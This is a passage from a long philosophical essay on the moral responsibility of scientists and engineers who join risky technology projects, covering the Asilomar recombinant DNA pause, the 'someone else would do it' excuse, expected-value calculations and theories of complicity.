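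Society could appoint overseers to do this thinking instead. Douglas points out that these overseers would need to follow the research at every stage and have the power to change it, and that scientists would then lose most of their independence. Scientists who want to keep that independence have to accept the responsibility that comes with it.

People who helped to create a hazard have a stronger duty to act. A neighbour who sees a fire spreading ought to raise the alarm, but the person who lit it ought to help put it out. If Collingridge was right about entrenchment, people who wait until the effects are clear may no longer be able to shape the technology.

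A movement called responsible innovation has tried to turn these ideas into a procedure. *Developing a framework of responsible innovation*, by Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, sets out four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. Roughly, researchers and their funders should explore what a technology might lead to, question their own purposes, listen to people outside the field, and change course when they learn something. The framework grew partly out of a British geoengineering project. Its engineers wanted to test a balloon and hose like those that might one day spray particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. The test would have sprayed only water, but its funder postponed it in 2011 after a review panel asked for more work on the wider implications, and the project's leader cancelled it the following year. Since the test was almost harmless, they were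 responding to where the technology might lead.

Genus and Stirling worry that responsible innovation can turn into a discussion of how to carry out a project already under way, when people should be asking whether to choose a different one. Anyone who joins a project to improve it therefore risks making it more acceptable without changing its direction.

These arguments apply mainly to people already taking part. A duty to drive carefully, for example, does not oblige anyone to drive. Special knowledge can also give outsiders a duty, but usually only to speak up. The chemists who realised in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons could damage the ozone layer had good reason to publish, but no duty to take jobs with refrigerator makers. Someone would have a duty to join only if they had a good chance of changing the technology from inside, had much less chance of changing it from outside, and could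 try without great sacrifice. Some people may be in that position, but probably few.

### Does this ask too much, and of whom?

Douglas holds participants to the standard that courts often use for negligence, under which people have to foresee what a reasonable person in their position would foresee. This is her reply to the objection that even a duty that falls only on participants might seem excessive, because nobody could think through every effect of their work. She thinks the standard is easier to apply to scientists than to most people, because they routinely discuss the implications of their research with one another. By this standard, the engineers who first put chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators were not negligent about the ozone layer.

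In a later talk, *The Aims of Science and Responsible Research*, Douglas (2018) separates the minimum that scientists must do from the ideals they might aim at. The distinction matters because expectations have risen. In *Scientific freedom and social responsibility*, Douglas (2021) notes that recent statements of scientists' responsibilities include benefiting humanity as well as treating research subjects ethically. Benefiting humanity is an attractive ideal, but it would be too demanding as a minimum, since an expert whose knowledge bears on twenty technologies cannot shape them all.

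The reasonable-person standard leaves out effects that nobody has thought of, which are a main source of cluelessness. Participants can hardly have a duty to prevent a harm they cannot conceive of. But even without knowing what the surprises will be, they can keep the technology easy to change, watch for unexpected effects and report what they find.

When a whole profession shares a duty, nobody may act on it, because each researcher can say that a hundred others know as much and have contributed as much. Politi (2024), in *The Collective Responsibilities of Science*, accepts that individual scientists may have no guidance on how to rank their different responsibilities, but argues that these responsibilities can fit together at the level of the group. Douglas similarly asks more of the scientific community than of its members, which reduces the burden on each person. But a group acts only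 when someone in it does, so it needs some way to decide who that should be. Often this depends on knowledge or position, because whoever first notices a danger, or chairs the meeting where it comes up, can do something the others cannot.

Collingridge saw another problem with relying on insiders more clearly than Douglas does. He thought experts tend to be too optimistic about their own technologies and to serve the large organisations that commission their advice. Genus and Stirling give the example of lead. In the 1930s a single scientist was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and his findings came to determine the limit for safe exposure, which was wrong. Insiders may be the only people who can see a danger, yet they have strong reasons to overlook it. So their duty should include letting outsiders check their work.

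### The case for holding back

The philosopher Hans Jonas started from similar premises and drew a more cautious conclusion. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he argued that responsibility is "a function of power and knowledge" (quoted in Carl Mitcham's essay for BBVA OpenMind). Earlier moral theories could concentrate on what people did to those around them, because nobody could do much to affect the distant future. Modern technology changed this, so Jonas proposed a new imperative, roughly that people should act only in ways compatible with the continuation of genuine human life.

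Jonas also thought that when forecasts conflict, people should give more weight to the worse one. People can live without the improvements an invention promises, but they could not recover from the end of humanity, and he thought nobody had the right to gamble with everyone's existence. Like Collingridge, he believed that technologies gather momentum, so people choose the first step freely but have much less freedom over later ones. In *The Heuristics of Fear*, he hoped that his warnings would prompt preventive action and so turn out to be false. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*.

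Warnings of this kind are hard to test. If no disaster follows, people may have heeded the warning, or there may never have been any danger. It can also be hard to say which of two forecasts is worse. Rotblat feared a German bomb and Bohr feared a nuclear arms race, and either could have appealed to Jonas's rule.

Jonas also addressed his imperative mainly to humanity acting together. An engineer who accepts it might either avoid a dangerous technology or join the work to slow it down, because someone can restrain a technology without withdrawing from it.

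Many laws and treaties contain a related idea, the precautionary principle. In the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require anyone proposing a risky activity to show first that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market protects some patients from side effects, but others may die waiting for it. Similarly, a country that avoided nuclear power out of caution and burned coal instead may well have chosen the deadlier option. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the Chernobyl accident killed roughly 35 people soon afterwards and will cause about 4,000 early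 deaths from cancer, while coal-fired electricity caused 13,200 deaths in the United States in 2010 alone. Sunstein suspects that the strong principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

He still accepts a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes, and he thinks it can be worth paying to avoid irreversible harm, much as an investor pays for the option to decide later. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner narrows the principle in another way, using conditions John Rawls set for choosing the option with the best worst case. In Gardiner's version, people should take precautions when they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and the risky options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept. These outcomes must also be realistic.

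The narrower principle is a considerable improvement, but it would not have helped the Allied physicists in 1942, because staying out could also have ended in catastrophe. It works best when people can wait without giving up much, and in 1974 a group of biologists decided they could.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to do this with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), one of Berg's students mentioned the plan at a workshop in 1971, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object to putting the virus's genes into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Berg consulted other scientists and then postponed that part of the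 experiment.

By the summer of 1973, researchers had a much easier way to combine DNA. When one of them described it at a conference, two participants asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. Those present voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. Within months, the Academy had asked Berg to form a committee, which gave a few named people the job of dealing with a problem that belonged to the whole field.

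The committee published its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), that July. The eleven signatories asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria or other viruses. The signatories acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would have to wait. Everyone observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

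The pause created a difficulty, because biologists could not learn how dangerous the experiments were without doing some of them. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who took part in the conference that followed, asking how anyone could find out "without taking a minimum of risk". The conference brought about 150 scientists to Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and their answer was to do the experiments under containment.

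Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The safest experiments required only routine rules, such as wearing laboratory coats and banning food, while the most dangerous required air locks, treated exhaust air and a shower on the way out. Researchers would also develop bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, which the conference participants thought could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. The participants still wanted to defer some work, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. Precautions would be strictest at first and change as people learned more about the risks.

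The conference led to guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1976, as the Embryo Project Encyclopedia records, and NIH relaxed them in stages from 1978. Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. Researchers had also discovered that DNA moves between species in nature, which largely removed the fear that moving it in a laboratory would upset evolution. If the experiments had been very dangerous, some harm should have appeared once NIH loosened the rules. So the pause was probably unnecessary, though it was reasonable given what people knew in 1974, and it delayed research by only a few months.

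The circumstances were unusually favourable. Molecular biology had a small elite whose members met often, and many of them relied on NIH funding. The academy's backing made the appeal harder to dismiss as the whim of a few Americans. The signatories named particular experiments and called for a conference early the next year, so other scientists knew what they were giving up and roughly for how long. There were also no products or customers to defend yet, though one signatory, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The scientists also raised the alarm about their own work despite having strong incentives to keep quiet, and Berg thinks this won the public's trust.

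If so, it did not win everyone's. Fredrickson, who directed NIH when it issued the guidelines, recounts about five years of angry hearings, town meetings, draft laws and attempts to stop the research in court. Critics also complained that the participants at Asilomar had ignored biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes. Berg answered that these possibilities were still far off and that the meeting had to deal with the immediate risks to health. The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible, but it also makes the case much better evidence about preventing laboratory accidents than about whether a profession can govern how others use its discoveries.

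Berg himself doubted that the approach would work for later controversies, in which people have money at stake or disagree about basic values. In other fields, commercial rivalry alone would make a similar agreement harder to reach, for example one on pacing (deliberately limiting how fast AI improves).

The biologists stopped particular experiments but stayed in the field and helped write the rules under which the work resumed, so their choice does not clearly count as either joining or withdrawing. Their restraint was effective largely because they were the people who would otherwise have done the research.

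### Joining with the option to leave

A single person can take Collingridge's advice as well, by treating the decision to join as something to correct later. Suppose that joining a project costs 1 in time and effort, and that staying out is worth 0. There is a 0.3 chance that the project turns out well, in which case staying is worth +10. There is a 0.7 chance that it turns out badly, in which case staying is worth −4. For someone who commits in advance to staying whatever happens, the expected value of joining is:

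−1 + (0.3 × 10) + (0.7 × −4) = −0.8

This person should refuse. Now suppose that someone else will find out which way the project is going before their work has done any harm, and will leave if the news is bad. They lose only the cost of entry in that case, so the expected value is:

−1 + (0.3 × 10) + (0.7 × 0) = +2

The option to leave is therefore worth 2.8, which makes joining a good choice instead of a bad one. It also means a person can be much less sure about the technology and still have good reason to join. The committed person should join only if the chance of a good outcome is above about 0.36, while the person who will leave needs only a chance above 0.1.

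People do not always leave when they planned to. If *q* is the probability that the person fails to leave after things have gone badly, the value of joining becomes:

2 − 2.8*q*

This is negative when *q*, the chance of staying when one should go, is above about 0.71. That threshold is easier to exceed than it looks, because *q* includes the chance of missing the bad news as well as the chance of ignoring it. Suppose the person has a 0.6 chance of recognising that the project has gone wrong and, if they do, a 0.4 chance of acting on it. They will leave in only 24% of the bad cases, so *q* is 0.76 and joining is worth about −0.13.

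Neither of those probabilities is especially low. Rotblat got his news in a single conversation, but evidence about most projects comes gradually, and each piece is easy to explain away. Meanwhile, people get used to their salaries, make friends at work and have problems they want to finish solving, so they may stay, as most of Rotblat's colleagues did. Someone who expects to do better should probably write down beforehand what would make them leave, and show it to a friend who doesn't work there.

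The plan also has to be far more reliable when the possible harm is greater. If staying on in the bad case is worth −40 instead of −4, the value of joining is 2 − 28*q*, which is negative when *q* is above about 0.07. Few people can be more than 90% sure that they would both notice the problem and leave. So Jonas's caution applies more strongly to joining a project that might end in catastrophe than to joining one that might only disappoint.

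Even someone who is certain to leave if the project turns out to be harmful may leave too late. If their work has already done 3 units of harm by the time they learn this, the value of joining falls from +2 to −0.1. Before accepting the job, they should ask when the first real evidence about the project will come in and how much of their work other people will be using by then.

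## Does it matter that someone else would do the work anyway?

Several earlier calculations gave staying out a value of 0, as if a job disappeared when someone turned it down. Usually somebody else takes it, and many people have used this to excuse work they admit does harm. In 2002 Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, said the country could shut down its defence industry, but the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will*, a short essay against this excuse, opens with his remark. Companies make much the same argument about their rivals.

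### From an excuse to a reason

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, considered a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will do it if they refuse. Glover pointed out that hired killers and torturers could say this too, and that hardly anyone would accept it from them. But he also thought that people who judge acts by the difference they make would find the argument very hard to answer, because the scientist's refusal protects nobody if the same weapons exist either way.

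In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used the same reasoning to recommend careers. He imagined a graduate called Sophie. If she would save ten lives a week as a charity worker and the next candidate would save nine, she saves only one extra life a week by taking the job. If she instead takes a highly paid job and gives away most of her pay, nearly all the good it does is extra, because the person who would otherwise have had the job would probably have kept the money.

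MacAskill then argued that it is often better to earn money for charity in a morally controversial industry, such as oil or arms, than to do harmless work for less. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company. Her replacement would probably have caused at least as much carbon dioxide to enter the atmosphere, and her donations help people who would otherwise have got nothing from the post. MacAskill thinks that if the world's worst-off people understood all this, every one of them would ask her to take the job. This is the excuse in its strongest form, because joining now helps some people and leaves nobody worse off. (He was ranking careers by how much altruistic reason there is to choose them, and did not claim that anyone had a duty to take such a job.)

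### Harm and integrity

Most people think it is wrong to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, and pursuing a harmful career to fund good causes can look similar. MacAskill replies that the patient would have lived if the surgeon had done nothing, while climate change would hurt people just as much if Sophie, in his example, didn't work for the petrochemical company.

MacAskill admits that some jobs change who gets hurt. A trader who speculates in wheat makes different trades from the ones her replacement would have made, so she may harm people who would otherwise have escaped. He thinks she can still justify the job because she does not intend the harm, but only if she does less harm than her replacement would, or if her donations do far more good than her work does harm. This defence works less well for a weapons designer, because weapons are meant to be able to kill.

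MacAskill's test case is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them inefficient and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Anyone who objects to all work for immoral organisations has to explain why Schindler acted well. The example is good but unusual, because Schindler knew whom he was saving and could see that his factories were underproducing. Most employees who hope to do less harm than their replacement would never find out whether they do.

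The objection from integrity is that such a career can betray a person's deepest commitments. The philosopher Bernard Williams gives the example of George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job helping to make them. MacAskill accepts the objection in George's case, but says that many graduates have no deep commitment against oil or finance, and that others have one that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner who refuses to work for an oil company because she wants lower emissions may have overlooked how much she could lower them with her salary. Friedrich Engels hated his job at a capitalist firm but kept it to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing the job would have.

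This reply works for people committed to an outcome, such as lower emissions, but not for someone committed simply to not making weapons. That person makes no mistake in refusing, even if the number of weapons stays the same.

### Calculating the difference

Suppose a person in a certain job would cause 100 units of harm, and a less careful replacement would cause 120. Let *r* be the probability that the employer fills the post if this person refuses. The harm that joining adds is then:

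100 − 120*r*

If the employer is certain to fill the post (*r* = 1), this comes to −20, so joining prevents 20 units of harm. If *r* is 0.5, joining adds 40 units. Joining adds harm whenever *r* is below 100/120, or about 0.83. So if harm is all that matters, people who are 80% sure that someone worse would replace them should still refuse.

MacAskill's colleague Benjamin Todd came to think that 80,000 Hours had overstated the importance of replaceability. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), he apologised for presenting it too simply and for using it as a partial defence of harmful jobs. He wrote that when a skilled candidate declines a job, the employer often hires nobody because there is no suitable substitute. He added that even if replaceability halves a person's effect, someone in a very harmful job still does a lot of harm.

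In his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) had already noted the further complication that the replacement leaves another job, which someone else may take, and so on down a chain.

Suppose the replacement would come from a similar job in which they cause 60 units of harm. If they left, that job would stay empty half the time, and otherwise go to someone who causes the same harm. Their move would then prevent 30 units on average. A refusal that brings in the replacement now leads to 120 − 30 = 90 units of harm overall, so joining adds:

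100 − 90*r*

This is positive for any value of *r*, so joining does harm even if the employer is certain to fill the post. But joining could prevent harm if the replacement would otherwise do useful work, such as inspecting factories for safety. Suppose their leaving that work would cause 30 units of harm. Joining then adds 100 − 150*r* units of harm, which is negative if *r* is above about 0.67.

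Nobody can trace such a chain of replacements person by person, but it must end either with somebody entering from outside the industry or with a post staying empty. If everyone who moves already works in the industry, the industry ends up one worker short, though probably in one of its less important posts. To know what refusing would achieve, a candidate therefore needs to ask whether the whole industry would have fewer people, not only whether this employer would find someone.

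The answer depends on the labour market. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd explains that an extra willing worker pushes wages down slightly, which leads employers to hire slightly more people. He guesses that each person who joins adds about half a worker on average. Todd offered no data for this figure, which his interviewer called suspiciously convenient.

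He is more convincing about the extremes. When many people compete for a fixed number of places in a profession, each newcomer only displaces someone else. A fast-growing company may hire everyone it can find who is good enough, so each person who joins adds to its workforce, perhaps for several years. Industries built around a new technology often grow quickly, so "someone else will do it" may be least true in industries whose effects are hardest to foresee.

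### Where the excuse goes wrong

Employers usually offer a job first to the person they think will do it best. If the work is useful, the replacement would therefore achieve less, sometimes much less. If the work is harmful, the replacement may do less damage. Suppose the first choice would cause 100 units of harm and a less able replacement would cause 80. If *r* is the probability that the replacement would be hired, joining adds 100 − 80*r* units of harm, which is at least 20 even if replacement is certain. People who expect to do less harm than their replacement are therefore assuming that their greater care will reduce harm by more than their greater skill increases it.

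One person's refusal can also matter more than it seems when a project needs a minimum number of people. Suppose a weapons project needs 20 rare specialists. If 25 are willing, one refusal changes nothing, but if exactly 20 are willing, any one of them can stop the project by refusing. Specialists seldom know which situation they are in, so they have to consider the chance that their refusal would be decisive. If that chance is 1% and the project would cause 100,000 units of harm, refusing prevents an expected 1,000 units.

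The philosopher Derek Parfit warned in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) against ignoring such small chances when the stakes are high. He noted that an engineer designing a nuclear reactor should not disregard a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

Some harms have no sharp threshold and grow as more people contribute. Glover imagines 100 bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm, as much as the week before. People who say that their contribution to a harmful technology is too small to matter often make the bandits' mistake. But the example does not refute someone who really would be replaced, because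 the villagers would have gone hungry anyway if another bandit had been waiting to take the same beans.

A refusal can change the probability *r*. Glover thinks that a scientist who turns down weapons research on principle makes such work a little less respectable, and can then campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover wrote that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". In the original example, joining prevents 8 units of harm if *r* is 0.9. If a public refusal would put off enough other candidates to lower *r* to 0.8, joining adds 4 units of harm. Refusals can also lead to more refusals, much as people abandon a falling currency because others are abandoning it.

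Glover does not think such side effects are always decisive. People would have noticed if Bertrand Russell had refused a job, but they pay little attention to most scientists. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might reasonably conclude that refusing would do more harm than good.

Taking the job can also have side effects. A scientist who plans to limit the damage by working slowly has to deceive colleagues every day, and Glover doubts that people can keep such habits out of the rest of their lives. MacAskill sees a similar danger that well-paid colleagues will wear down a donor's ideals. He suggests publicly announcing one's plans to give, so that it would be embarrassing to drop them, but a scientist who is secretly working slowly cannot announce that plan.

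The person making the calculation usually wants the job, which is a reason to distrust the figures. Butterflies and Wheels observes that people mostly use the excuse that someone else would do the work when they have something to gain. The Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good*, a reply to MacAskill on an Oxford ethics blog, adds that a banker can easily count the lives a donation saves but can hardly estimate his or her share of the harm banking does. The banker also feels less responsible for harm that many people cause together.

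Small errors can reverse the result. Someone who estimates *r* at 0.95 and the replacement's harm at 120 units will conclude that joining prevents 14 units of harm. If the true figures are 0.85 and 105, joining adds about 11. 80,000 Hours suggests asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you. This is a sensible check on *r*, but employers are unlikely to know how much harm the next candidate would do.

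### When everyone can use the excuse

The excuse that someone else would do the work anyway can be true for several people at once. Suppose only five engineers can build a harmful device, and each would build it if the others refused. Whoever builds it can truthfully say that refusing would have changed nothing. But if all five had refused, nobody would have built it.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, discusses a similar puzzle about thousands of factories. The wind spreads their pollution so widely that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any single factory. Each owner can apparently say that one molecule harms nobody, although together the factories make many people ill. Kagan thinks each owner does make a difference. The engineers' excuse is harder to answer, because someone else is ready to take over their work.

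A common reply is "What if everyone did that?" Following the philosopher David Lyons, Glover argues that the answer depends on how one describes the act. It would be terrible if every biologist worked on weapons. But the scientist is only taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. If everyone did only that, there would be no more weapons than before. Glover also thinks it dangerous to leave what others will do out of the description. A country might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then find that no other country had.

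Parfit imagines two people who shoot him at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shot makes a difference, given the other, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither person acted wrongly. He concludes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act itself harms nobody.

Parfit still accepted that in other cases it matters whether someone else would do the work. In one case, four people have to stand on a platform to raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners, and a fifth person is ready to step in. Parfit thought one of the four should go and save ten people elsewhere, since the miners would survive anyway.

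It is unclear how Parfit's principle applies to the five engineers. Both people in his example fired a shot, but only one engineer built the device, and the other four were merely willing to. One could reply that all five acted by applying for the job, and that together they ensured the employer would find somebody. This seems right when people compete for a post, but it is harder to blame people who would have been willing to do the work but never applied.

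Kagan asks what people should do when their group's duty conflicts with their own. Suppose an engineer who refuses a job will certainly be replaced by someone who would cause 120 units of harm instead of 100. The engineer can prevent 20 units by taking the job, but a group of five engineers could prevent all of the harm by refusing together. Parfit advises people to ask whether they belong to a group that could achieve a better result, and whether they could persuade the others. The biologists who called for the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research persuaded the others in their field. An engineer who tries to persuade the others and fails still has to decide whether to take the job.

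### Which moral theories accept it

Consequentialists accept the excuse if refusing would make no difference, counting its effects on other people's choices. Butterflies and Wheels denies this, arguing that an act with bad consequences is simply wrong. But consequentialists compare an act with its alternatives, and here the alternative is just as bad. Rule consequentialists, who ask which rules would have the best results if everyone followed them, will usually reject the excuse. A rule that allowed harmful work whenever someone else was willing to do it would allow nearly all harmful work.

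Most other theories reject it for at least some acts. Todd's example is that shooting a man is still wrong even if a hitman was about to do it. MacAskill also refuses to defend what he calls reprehensible careers, such as working as a hitman or trafficking children. One of his reasons is that a morally sensitive person could hardly bring themselves to do such work. The Uehiro Centre piece replies that people who think of themselves as good often do terrible things. Pablo Escobar, the Colombian drug lord, built houses and schools and probably thought he was a national hero.

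In a comment on that piece, Richard Chappell proposed a clearer limit. In his view, replaceability may excuse work that does harm indirectly, as some banking does, but not acts that are wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of people's rights. The blogger replied with the example of ten hitmen who each give their victim a dose of poison too small to kill on its own. Chappell's limit seems right for direct killing. It gives less guidance on a new technology, because hundreds of people may each contribute a little before anyone knows whether the result will violate anyone's rights.

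### Leaving a job

The same reasoning applies to resigning as to turning the job down. If the company would quickly find someone just as good, resigning prevents little harm. Someone who joined because "they would only hire somebody else" cannot consistently claim that resigning would seriously harm the company. They may still have reasons to leave that do not depend on the results, such as George's.

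But the probability of a replacement may have fallen since the engineer joined, because after several years an engineer often knows things about a project that no outsider does. If *r* was 0.9 when the engineer joined, joining prevented 8 units of harm. If *r* has since fallen to 0.6, staying adds 100 − 72 = 28 units of harm, so the engineer may now have good reason to leave a job that it was right to take.

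Replaceability also reduces the good that people do by staying. Suppose a safety engineer prevents 50 units of harm a year, and the company is certain to find a replacement who would prevent 45. The engineer then prevents only 5 more units a year by staying. An engineer who discounts the harm they do because someone else would do it has to discount the good in the same way.

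## When does taking part make someone complicit?

Someone who builds part of a technology for a company may have no say in what others do with it, but may still share responsibility if the company does something wrong. Philosophers call this complicity. The usual example is the driver who takes a robber to the bank. The robber is the principal, who commits the wrong, and the driver is an accomplice, who contributes to it.

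Suppose a firm has engineered a microbe to digest plastic and plans to release it at sea to clear up waste. The firm hopes the microbe will die off once the waste is gone, but it could spread ashore and eat through water pipes, electrical insulation and hospital equipment. Nobody yet knows which will happen. Ana, a safety engineer at the firm, tests whether the microbe can survive outside seawater, and a regulator will read her reports before deciding whether to allow the release.

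### Three accounts of complicity

The legal philosopher John Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that principals and accomplices all make a causal contribution to a wrong, but accomplices make theirs through what the principals do. A parent who goes away for a month and leaves a toddler locked in the house without food kills the child. If the parent instead fails to stop somebody else from poisoning the child, the poisoner is the killer and the parent is at most an accomplice. Help that has no effect on the principal does not make someone an accomplice, just as a failed attempt at murder is not murder. So if Ana's reports play some part in the regulator's approval, she has contributed to whatever wrong the firm does by releasing the microbe. If the regulator never opens the reports, she has not contributed through them.

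Gardner argues that someone can be complicit in a wrong that would have happened without their help. Someone who lends a burglar tools has assisted the burglary even if the burglar could have got in some other way. Gardner therefore rejects the arms dealers' defence that somebody else would have sold the weapons. Rivals' sales can justify a dealer's own only if he sells in order to prevent them, and dealers who use this defence plainly do not sell for that reason.

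An act can contribute to a result without making a difference to it, like each of the simultaneous shots in Derek Parfit's example. In *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, Katz (2023) gives one way to explain this: something is a cause if it is a necessary member of some group of conditions that was enough to produce the result. If 10,000 strangers each hit a man with a rock, and any ten rocks would have killed him, every rock belongs to such a group and so counts as a cause. Katz admits that it is harder to say why such a tiny contribution should matter morally. Many employees of a large firm are in roughly the same position as the rock throwers.

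The philosopher Christopher Kutz does not require a person to have made a causal difference to be complicit. He was struck by the testimony of people who took part in the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War, who felt accountable for what they had done together, whatever difference each had made. Kutz holds people accountable for what a group does if they intentionally join in, "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Pauer-Studer, 2018, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*). Their accountability rests on their intention to do their part in a shared project, as when one friend buys the wine for a picnic and another buys the cheese.

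Kutz expects people to deny that they have any such intention. He describes Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings whose university laboratory takes money from the US Defense Department to study a technology with likely military uses. Miriam says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. Ana could similarly say she only tests microbes, but she knows the firm runs the tests to get its product released. On Kutz's account, she shares accountability for the release even if the regulator ignores her reports.

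Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology, since some people can deceive themselves about their work without any strain. Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, thinks Kutz's principle spreads accountability too widely. Suppose a man knows that his workmates want to play rugby in a park, so he clears the pitch for them by shouting at some picnickers and spitting in their salad. He is trying to help the game, but his workmates are surely not accountable for how he treated the picnickers. By Kutz's reasoning, Ana might be accountable for a bribe that a salesman paid an inspector to help the release, even if she had never heard of the salesman.

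Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, agree with Gardner that an accomplice has to contribute causally, although they also count an act that could have been expected to contribute. They do not require the accomplice to join in the wrong or share its purpose. In their 2017 précis of the book, they distinguish accomplices from people who commit a wrong together, who are all principals and each bear full responsibility. They are mainly interested in how much blame an accomplice deserves, for which they give this formula:

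pro tanto blameworthiness for an act of complicity = function of (badness of the principal wrongdoing, responsibility for the contributory act, extent of the contribution, extent of shared purpose with the principal wrongdoer)

"Pro tanto" blame is blame before considering what might outweigh it. Badness describes the wrong itself, not the person who commits it. In one of their examples, Sam makes Jim shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acts under duress.

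To be responsible, an accomplice must act voluntarily and must know, or be someone who could and should have known, both that they are contributing and that the principal's act is wrong. If any of these three conditions is missing, the accomplice bears no blame. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary, gives the formula for blame as (R × B × C) + (R × S), where the letters stand for responsibility, badness, contribution and shared purpose. R multiplies both terms, so a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint bears no blame, however much this helps the robbers.

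Lawford-Smith lists six things that determine the size of a contribution, including how essential the act is, how close it comes to the wrong, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the contributor helped to make the plan. Ana acts voluntarily and her reports matter a good deal to the approval, but she did not plan the release and does not want any pipes to fail. She would therefore deserve more blame than the firm's cook and less than the director who ordered the release. Judging contributions by degree seems a better way to think about a large firm than sorting its staff into the guilty and the innocent. But Ana can be blamed only if she contributed to a wrong and had some way of knowing that it was wrong.

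### When nobody knows whether there will be a wrong

Donohue (2021) points out in *A Deliberative Conception of Moral Complicity* that one person can be complicit in another's wrong only if the other commits it. Until then, the first person is merely open to complicity. When Ana signs a report, nobody knows whether the release will harm anyone.

Suppose a second firm releases a similar microbe, and its safety engineer, Beth, does the same work as Ana with the same information. Ana's microbe dies off, but Beth's destroys a city's water pipes. If the wrong is causing the damage, Beth is complicit and Ana is not, although they made the same choice for the same reasons.

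Lepora and Goodin can avoid this result because, as Brock (2016) explains in *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation*, they assess acts by what people could have known at the time. If nobody could have foreseen the damage, the responsibility factor is zero, and Beth is no more to blame than Ana. Kutz's principle is harsher because it covers harms as well as wrongs. Under it, Beth could be accountable for the pipes even if her firm had taken every reasonable precaution.

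Lawford-Smith suggests a way for shoppers to deal with not knowing which purchase will lead a retailer to order more clothes from a sweatshop. If each purchase has a one-in-100 chance of doing so, someone who makes 100 purchases will, on average, have been complicit once. (The chance of having been complicit at least once is about 63%.) This is reasonable for shopping, where people buy many things and the exploitation is already happening, but Ana's firm plans a single release, and nobody has a reliable figure for the danger. A small chance of being complicit is also not the same as being complicit.

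### Is imposing the risk already a wrong?

Perhaps the firm does wrong just by taking the risk. Suppose a man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the stranger never learns what happened. Most people would say that the man still wronged the stranger, and that anyone who lent him the gun for this purpose was complicit. Likewise, a firm that exposes people to a grave risk without their consent may wrong them even if its microbe dies off. If so, Ana and Beth are equally complicit.

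According to this answer, any wrong happens when the firm releases the microbe, so Ana does not have to wait decades to find out whether there was one. She needs to know how thoroughly the firm has tested the microbe and whether anyone has asked the people who depend on those pipes. She can find out both, even though she cannot predict what the microbe will do. While the microbe stays in a sealed laboratory, she is at most helping to prepare a wrong that the firm has not yet committed.

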